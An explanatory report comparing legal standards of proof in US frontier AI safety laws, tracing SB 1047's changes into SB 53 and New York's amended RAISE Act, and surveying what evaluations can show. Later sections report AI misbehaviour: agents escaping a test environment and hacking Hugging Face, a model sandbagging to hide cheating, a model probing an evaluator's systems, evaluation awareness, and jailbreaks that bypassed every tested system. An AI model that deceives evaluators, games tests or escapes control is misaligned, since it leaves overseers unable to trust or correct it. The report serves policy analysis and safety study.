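# Legal Standards of Proof for AI Safety: Certification, Assurance, Reasonable Care and State of the Art

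## What can a law ask an AI developer to show?

Safety laws for advanced AI apply to the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and they differ in what those companies have to show. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and members of both houses of Congress are working on federal ones. Some proposals would bar a developer from releasing a model until someone had vouched for its safety. Others would require the developer to take sensible precautions, or to write a safety plan and follow it.

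Comparing these demands requires terms from both law and computer science, and people in the two fields easily misunderstand each other. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2023) describes how lawyers at the meeting took "pre-training" to mean preparing data before training starts, while engineers use the word for an early, general-purpose phase of training itself.

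### The thing under test

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The law's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

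The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

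An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks, record its responses and score them. One evaluation might test whether a model can find security holes in software, and another might test whether it cheats when cheating would earn a better score.

Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. To train a model, engineers write a mathematical function, the objective, that scores the model's outputs. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs, to improve the scores. Cooper and colleagues call what people want from the model the "goal", and note that it "cannot be written directly in math". A model can therefore score very well on the objective and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

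This is also why testing a trained neural network differs from inspecting a bridge. A bridge inspector has drawings, and engineers chose each beam for a purpose and know how that grade of steel behaves under load. A bridge also doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Nobody chose the network's weights one by one, and no drawing records what each of them is for. Testers mostly have to study the model's outputs in a sample of situations and hope that the sample resembles the situations in which the model will be used.

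Even a very large sample of tests cannot distinguish a model that hides a trait during testing from one that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias, but deny that such tests can show the absence of deception or of a hidden objective. They also think that methods for reading a network's internals are not yet mature enough to fill this gap alone. A test that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence for a network than for a bridge, although their argument does not establish how often real models hide anything.

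### Conduct, proof and burden

Lawyers keep apart three things that debates about AI often run together.

A standard of conduct is what a law requires someone to do or achieve. For example, a driver must take reasonable care on the road.

A standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be of a fact. (Debates about AI also use the phrase loosely, for whatever a law accepts as enough evidence of safety.) Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, described three levels for the US Supreme Court:

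- Preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, means more likely than not. It decides an ordinary dispute over money.
- Clear and convincing evidence is harder to reach. Nolo, a legal publisher, gives the example of a social services agency that wants to take children from their parents.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is what a prosecutor needs for a criminal conviction.

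Burger explained that the level of proof required determines how the two sides share the risk of a mistake. In a money dispute, they share it about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

*Addington* was about confining a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, but its reasoning also bears on AI. Frank Addington did not contest the facts about his past conduct, and he conceded that he was mentally ill. The dispute was over whether he was probably dangerous. He asked for the criminal standard, and the Court refused, partly because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that Burger saw "a serious question" whether a state could ever prove future dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal standard works, he wrote, because it deals with "specific, knowable facts". The Court also thought a bare preponderance too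 weak for a decision that takes away someone's liberty, so it chose a standard between the two. Forecasting what an AI model will do after release is similar, because experts in an unsettled science have to predict behaviour. A legislature that demands near-certainty about such forecasts may end up with no approvals, or with experts who claim more confidence than they have.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. (Lawyers also use the phrase for the separate duty to come forward with evidence.) In *Schaffer v. Weast*, Justice O'Connor (2005) describes a dispute in which moving the burden changed an administrative judge's ruling. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted their school district to pay for a private school. The judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal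 court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on whichever side is asking for a change, which is the usual rule in American civil cases.

Courts need a rule like this because they must find that a disputed fact either happened or did not. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", with the burden of proof resolving any doubt. Evaluation results usually come as rates and ranges, so someone has to convert them into a yes or a no.

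On the balance of probabilities, the burden of proof seldom decides a case because, as O'Connor remarked, very few cases end in an exact tie. At a higher standard, the burden matters far more, since the side that carries it loses whenever the evidence falls short of the standard, even if the evidence favors that side. A call for "a high standard of proof" in AI law therefore means little unless it is clear who must meet it. A high standard protects the public from doubtful models if developers must prove safety, but it protects developers and allows doubtful models to be released if the government must prove danger.

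Under an old fairness argument, the side that holds the information should bear the burden of proof. For AI, that would usually be the developer. The parents in *Schaffer* made this argument about their school district. O'Connor called it their most plausible argument, but answered that the rule was far from universal and that the statute had already addressed the imbalance by giving parents a right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation. An AI law can likewise either shift the burden to the developer or leave it where it is and give the other side access to the evidence.

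### Five questions for any safety law

These distinctions, and the difference between judging a model in advance and judging it after an accident, raise five questions about any AI safety law or bill.

1. What must be true? It might be that the model is safe, that the developer took proper precautions, or only that the developer did what it promised. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced a planned House bill, Representative Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. That is a claim about the developer's work. A student can do all the homework and still get the answer wrong.

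2. How sure must someone be? A legislature can name a level of confidence, or stay silent. California's did the latter: each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the statute sets no degree of confidence for deciding that a model falls below them.

3. Who must be convinced? Candidates include the developer's own staff, a hired auditor, a government agency, and a judge or jury. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft under which the government could block a model and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. An official would decide first, then, and a judge might decide again. In September 2026 the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

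4. When? Before release, the evidence consists of tests and forecasts. After harm, a court can see what went wrong, but the harm has happened, and with a catastrophic risk that is rather the problem. Some duties recur on a schedule whatever happens, such as the yearly audits that large developers will face in Illinois from 2028.

5. Who loses if nobody knows? *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper on risk management for high-risk AI, makes the case for putting the risk on developers. On that view regulators could demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and can keep certain risks below acceptable levels, and a mere lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, appears to lean the other way in a confidential draft bill that the news outlet Politico obtained. Going by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only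 if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Release would then be the default, and a government that could not establish the threat would have no ground to stop it.

### Five families of standard

Lawmakers have mostly drawn their answers from five families of standard.

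Certification is a decision, made before release, that a product meets a stated level of safety. Aviation regulators certify airliner designs this way. A product cannot be released without certification, so unresolved doubt counts against the developer.

Under an assurance standard, an outside party examines the evidence for a claim and vouches for it. The usual aim is reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. What this shows depends heavily on which claim the outsider examines. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with their own published standards.

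Reasonable care means taking the precautions that a sensible person with the same knowledge and role would take. Failing to take them is negligence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, says that a professional AI developer is measured against a prudent expert in the field. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of frontier development, notes that following common industry practice is not always enough, because courts look to reasonable practice. It adds that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can carry legal weight for the same reason.

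In law, "state of the art" means the level that technology or knowledge has reached. That level rises as the field advances, so testing that satisfied the law in January could fall short by December even if the developer changed nothing.

Laws in the last family require a developer to publish a plan and follow it. California's law makes large developers write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer.

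Laws and bills mix these approaches. Illinois combines a published plan with an outside audit. The Senate draft that Stan describes would pair a duty of care with a government power to stop a release, so a developer could face one test before releasing a model and a different one if something later goes wrong.

### An invented example

This section applies all five standards to the same hypothetical case. A developer wants to release a new frontier model. It has tested the model on 30,000 simulated tasks, each of which gave the model a chance to sabotage the work, for instance by planting a flaw in code it was supposed to repair. The testers saw no sabotage, but the model sometimes remarks that it is being tested. This ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves.

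An outside evaluator had three weeks of access to the model. Some of the safeguards against misuse, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, still fail when a user works to get around them. The developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk and has followed it.

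## How did American AI bills move from proof of safety to published plans?

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Over the next six months, the bill's central requirement for developers went through three different standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Exactly a year later, he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which contains none of the three standards. New York then made a similar retreat in about three months.

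SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 later kept. From June 2024, the computing power also had to cost more than $100 million. The bill targeted mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar size.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

The March 2024 text of SB 1047 relied on a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, a developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one after allowing a reasonable margin for safety. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms, and causing that harm would have been significantly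 harder without the model.

This was difficult, partly because the definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A model that refused to help with a nerve agent would still fail if a specialist could retrain it to help. The developer also had to make its first attempt before training began, when there was no model to test and it could reason from little more than earlier models and its plans for the new one. It then had to certify its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

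The state didn't have to approve anything, although the name suggests a licence. A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model, but it had more duties. It had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the finished model. Before release, it had to add reasonable safeguards. It had to hold the model back only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

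So the March text set two standards. A developer had to meet a very high one to skip the extra duties, but only a much lower one to release the model. Much of the alarm about SB 1047 makes more sense as a reaction to the high standard alone.

A developer that made a good-faith error in its determination still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

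### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

By June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption" with a new test. Under the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The text also added a definition: "Reasonable assurance does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

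This lowered the confidence a developer needed without setting a new level. Read literally, the text might have allowed any level short of practical certainty. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high level of confidence, and a court would probably have started from that meaning, although under this text the developer was vouching for itself.

The claim stayed almost as broad as before. It still had to be a negative claim about everything the model could do and to allow for changes others might make after training. The developer's protocol also had to name the tests and results that would justify the claim, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure.

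Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a larger change: deleting the exemption and moving "reasonable assurance" into the safety protocol. The protocol would have to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm".

A model can have a hazardous capability without posing an unreasonable risk. It may contain enough knowledge of virology to be dangerous but pose little risk because its safeguards hold and the developer guards the weights well. In March, the developer of such a model could not have made the determination, but under the committee's wording it could comply in full. This change probably mattered more than the swap from "exclude" to "assurance", though it attracted much less argument.

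The committee's version also required a certificate from an outside auditor starting in 2028, and it banned commercial or public release if the risk was unreasonable. The committee's analysis nonetheless called the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow.

### Did the critics misread "reasonable assurance"?

Opponents said the bill would make developers prove or guarantee that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe. In a letter, a group of Caltech researchers called such a demand "virtually impossible" to meet. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replied that, when the letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance and expressly disclaimed full or practical certainty. It concluded that the misreading had probably helped get the phrase "reasonable assurance" removed from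 the bill.

The penalty of perjury caused a similar dispute. Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. A developer that made a wrong forecast in good faith would not have committed it.

Brookings was right about the wording, because a bill that disclaims practical certainty does not require a guarantee. The critics' complaint fits the March text better, since "exclude the possibility" sounds like a demand for near-certainty, even when qualified by "reasonably".

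Part of their objection still holds. Brookings itself conceded that testers struggle to bring out everything a frontier model can do and that good methods were still being developed. Lowering the required confidence in a claim helps less if nobody knows how to measure that confidence. Chief Justice Burger had a similar worry in *Addington* about psychiatrists' forecasts of dangerousness, and he chose a lower standard of proof rather than none. The June drafts of SB 1047 tried something like this, but they did not say how much confidence was enough, so developers and their lawyers were bound to assume the worst.

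### Reasonable care, then a veto

On 15 August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and no developer can foresee every harm. The quality of the developer's protocol and risk investigation would count as evidence of reasonable care.

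Compliance with the bill now depended on how carefully the developer acted, whether or not its model caused harm. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases for centuries, so companies could at least look up how judges reason about it. Brookings expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. They also let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. Calvin explained that testing is often iterative, so a developer may not know at the outset which tests it will need.

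Another amendment allowed the state to seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Previously, the bill would have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before anything went wrong. Brookings considered this the most significant change and attributed it to a request from Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August. By the account in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, he thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain of it. He still worried about enforcement before harm, because the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction at any time and a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors. (Brookings described the Attorney General's remaining power more narrowly,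 as a power to sue once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.)

Amodei praised requiring companies to adopt a safety protocol "whose details are up to them" and to be honest with the public about it. He also welcomed the link between the protocol and liability, which would give companies a reason to write a good protocol. SB 53 later kept both requirements but dropped the link to a duty of care.

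OpenAI, Meta, Y Combinator, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress from California remained opposed. Opponents argued that the bill would burden smaller developers, damage open-source AI and regulate models when it should regulate their misuse.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted more evidence about what models could do, and where they were heading, before the state chose its rules.

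### What SB 53 put in their place

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

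Each large developer must now publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment, cybersecurity, the risks of using its own models internally, and several other topics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that seldom uses outside assessors could apparently satisfy the outside assessment item by stating how often it uses them.

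A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

Then there are incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of event:

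- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone does not excuse a careless statement.

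The bill had been stronger earlier in 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, its supporters dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) traced the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

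### What the state would have to prove

If California's Attorney General sues a developer for a penalty under SB 53, he must first show, from its computing records and financial accounts, that it is a large frontier developer. What else he must prove depends on the violation.

A missing framework is simple to prove because anyone can check whether it is on the company's website. For an unreported incident, the plaintiff has to show that the event met one of the four definitions and that the developer had discovered it. For a false statement, the plaintiff has to show that it was materially false or misleading. The developer will reply that it spoke reasonably and in good faith, and a court may have to decide which side bears the burden of proof on that point. For a broken framework, the plaintiff has to show what the framework required and how the company's conduct fell short. In an ordinary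 civil case, "more likely than not" would be enough for each of these facts.

Under SB 53, if a developer has no framework or has breached its own, the Attorney General does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone got hurt, which makes his job much easier. An unreported incident is harder to prove, since three of the four definitions of an incident require actual harm and the fourth requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. But proof that the model was dangerous would not be enough to win any of these cases. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* contrasts this with SB 1047, under which the Attorney General could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care threatened public safety. Under SB 53 he needs a specific failure, such as a missing document or a breach of the company's own framework. Steptoe, another law firm, gives similar examples, including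 a framework that the developer failed to update.

Much therefore depends on how the developer words its framework. One company might promise not to release any model that can, in its tests, guide a biology student through making a listed pathogen, while another promises to "consider assessment results as part of release decisions". If both release a model that failed such a test, the first company has broken the law and faces a penalty, even though its promise was more useful. The second has complied, provided that somebody considered the results.

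The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the large-developer rules cover, which take in just over $500 million a year. For a first violation, SB 1047's March text allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That would have been up to $10 million for a $100 million model.

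### New York drops its ban

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally went further than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban similar to the one in SB 1047's June text. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. The original Act also required a yearly outside audit and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

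Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that the amendments replaced the deployment ban and the audit with a frontier AI framework modelled on California's. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

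The final Act contains no part of the ban on unreasonable risk. The one remaining condition on deployment is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and its fee paid up to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The condition doesn't depend on how safe the model is, so a reckless release by a developer that meets it would not be unlawful under this provision.

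A developer could reimpose the old ban on itself. If its framework promised never to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, the duty to comply with the framework would make that promise enforceable. The developer would decide whether to make the promise and how to define "unreasonable".

In some respects New York is still stricter than California. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including further reporting requirements. But Davis Polk, a law firm, found that the final text of the Act prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk without providing a way to enforce that prohibition. The Attorney General can act on false statements about compliance with a framework, so those would carry more legal risk for a developer.

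Illinois later used much the same template and added an outside audit of compliance.

### The case for letting developers set the bar

The best argument for SB 53's approach is that legislators do not know which tests will matter in two years. AI changes so fast that a test written into a statute could be obsolete before anyone enforced it, and the companies hold most of the relevant expertise. A law that requires them to write down their methods and publish their results lets others examine their work, and lets the methods change without a new vote.

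*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and a dozen others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, while public bodies check what the companies claim. The report calls the law a first step and says more should follow.

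A more modest argument for published plans is that a company can now be fined for announcing a safety commitment and quietly dropping it. In 2024 some developers had no safety protocol or only a vague one, and Amodei complained that nothing guarded against misleading claims about these protocols. The change is a gain even if the commitments are poor, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks and ask why one is weaker than another.

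It is less clear how well the law produces evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators would clearly want to know about such an event, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and data theft causes neither.

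The Assembly committee's June 2024 draft of SB 1047 might have covered it. That draft required a report within 72 hours whenever a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not harm followed. There would still have been room to argue about "demonstrably". Wiener told Pho that Newsom's choice of the narrower law had been a mistake. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, who favour SB 53's design, also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Legislators could close this gap in the definitions without giving up frameworks that developers write themselves.

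### The case against

One objection to SB 53's design is that it lets developers set their own standards. Each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous, how to test for them and how much doubt to tolerate. A company under commercial pressure has reasons to choose lenient answers, and the penalties give it a further reason to choose vague ones.

SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. A company can therefore rewrite an inconvenient rule shortly before a release and explain the change afterwards. The main restraint is publicity, which works best on companies that care about their reputation.

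Defenders of SB 53 can rightly say that every alternative had a version of the same problem. The developer made its own safety determination under SB 1047's March text and wrote its own protocol under the August text. But both texts also contained a standard that the developer had not written, so a court could have found that a developer followed its protocol to the letter and was still careless. SB 53 gives courts no such standard, and the Attorney General has none either unless he finds one in another law.

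### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had failed to keep safety commitments that SB 53 had just made binding (Fortune, 2026). The group looked for mismatches between the framework and what OpenAI had published about the model, which shows how outsiders can use the law in practice. But only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and he does not appear to have announced one against any company in SB 53's first eleven months.

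After the Hugging Face hack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta acted mostly through older law. He opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

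SB 53 may still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs can base a claim under it on a violation of another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 was written to address both kinds of failure.

The older laws carry small penalties per violation. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each one, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But the older laws let a judge order changes. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI alter its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A nuisance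 claim also lets him argue that the testing endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI's framework promised.

None of this has been proved yet. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the hack.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The larger number emerged during a state investigation, after an attack on another company had drawn attention to the problem.

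### The invented developer under SB 53

The developer in the invented example saw no sabotage in 30,000 simulated tasks, but its model sometimes remarks that it is being tested, and users can still get around some of its safeguards. In this example, the company earns enough to count as a large frontier developer.

The developer can probably release the model, since it has followed its published plan. The plan has to cover the topics listed in California's SB 53, and before or at release the developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the outside evaluator's role. SB 53 sets no minimum number of tasks or period of access, so the outside evaluator's three weeks are enough, and three days would apparently be enough too, unless the plan promised more.

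Whether the weak safeguards break the law depends on what the developer promised in its plan. They do if it committed to withhold any model whose safeguards testers could defeat. If it promised only to apply mitigations and review whether they were adequate, it can offer the minutes of the review as evidence that it followed the plan.

The model's remarks about being tested create the most legal risk, because the developer might leave them out of its report. Suppose the report announces 30,000 tasks without sabotage but omits the remarks. Readers would think the result was stronger evidence than it is. The Attorney General could argue that the omission made the report materially misleading, and the developer would need a court to find the report reasonable as well as honest. If the report mentions the remarks and explains why they weaken the result, that argument is much weaker.

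The developer would then have told the public that its main safety test may not mean much, and it could release the model the same day. To stop the release under SB 53, the state would need to find a promise that the developer had broken, and evidence that the model might be hiding something would not be enough.

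## What can evaluation and alignment science show today?

A law stricter than SB 53 would make the hypothetical developer produce evidence about whether its model is hiding something, so it matters what evidence anyone can produce. A developer might claim that its model cannot do the harmful thing, that safeguards would prevent misuse, or that the model does not pursue aims of its own.

The most useful safety claim is that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, because that claim would be sufficient on its own. A model that cannot help to build a weapon poses no weapons risk, whoever uses it and however it tends to behave. A more capable model needs working safeguards against misuse, and its developer also needs good grounds for thinking it will not cause harm unprompted.

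### Can the model do the harmful thing?

In a dangerous-capability test, testers choose a severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and list the steps an attacker could not skip. They turn those steps into tasks, give the model suitable tools and score its attempts. If the model fails at any of these steps, they infer that it could not carry out the attack. The developer normally sets a threshold beforehand and takes stronger precautions if the model scores above it.

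A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the tools and instructions it was given. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They reword the instructions, write better software for the model to work with, allow more attempts and computing time, and sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks. It is hard to know when to stop, since somebody may soon find a better technique. This uncertainty was one of the difficulties with the March 2024 text of SB 1047.

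The tasks also have to be hard enough to show what a model cannot do. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but they were not hard enough to establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also misread some subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the test results, because setting a bound from testing alone would have required harder tasks that it had not yet built.

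Three months later METR (2026) assessed the successor, Mythos 5.1, mainly from what Anthropic told it and from trends in earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the draft summary, and METR approved the final text. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside assessor who works this way partly repeats the developer's evidence.

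Anthropic faces the same shortage of hard tests. It set out its view of catastrophic risk in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests cannot distinguish a model just below the danger threshold from one well above it. Anthropic still rated the risk as "low", though less confidently than before.

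METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk had been low. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, yet thought it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A well-informed outsider therefore could not say with confidence whether they had. This is awkward for a law that relies on such thresholds, as SB 53 does.

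A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's summary of work by the UK's AI Security Institute, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, reported that models could sandbag when told to, but that the institute had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. A case from Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos, recounted in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was hiding cheating rather than a dangerous ability, but it still lowered its own score to influence whoever read the result, which is behaviour a capability test has to rule out.

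Cheating can also push a model's score above its real skill at the task. The UK institute (AISI) built a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests and warned that the monitor's counts are lower bounds. In one misconfigured, unsolvable cybersecurity test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Anyone worried about cyberattacks would want to know about this attempt as well as the model's score.

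### Would the safeguards stop misuse?

If a model can perform a harmful task, its developer has to rely on safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block such requests or the answers to them. They also watch for suspicious accounts and guard the model's weights against theft.

Red-teamers test these defences by acting as attackers. They start with a list of things the model should never help with and try to get it to help anyway. They record which attempts work and how much time and skill each one takes. The developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and the red-teamers test the model again.

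In 2025, red-teamers at the UK institute looked for general ways to bypass a model's rules. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found some way past every system they tested. Red-teaming can therefore support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, for example that a casual user will probably fail where a patient expert would succeed, but it gives little support to a claim that nobody can bypass the rules.

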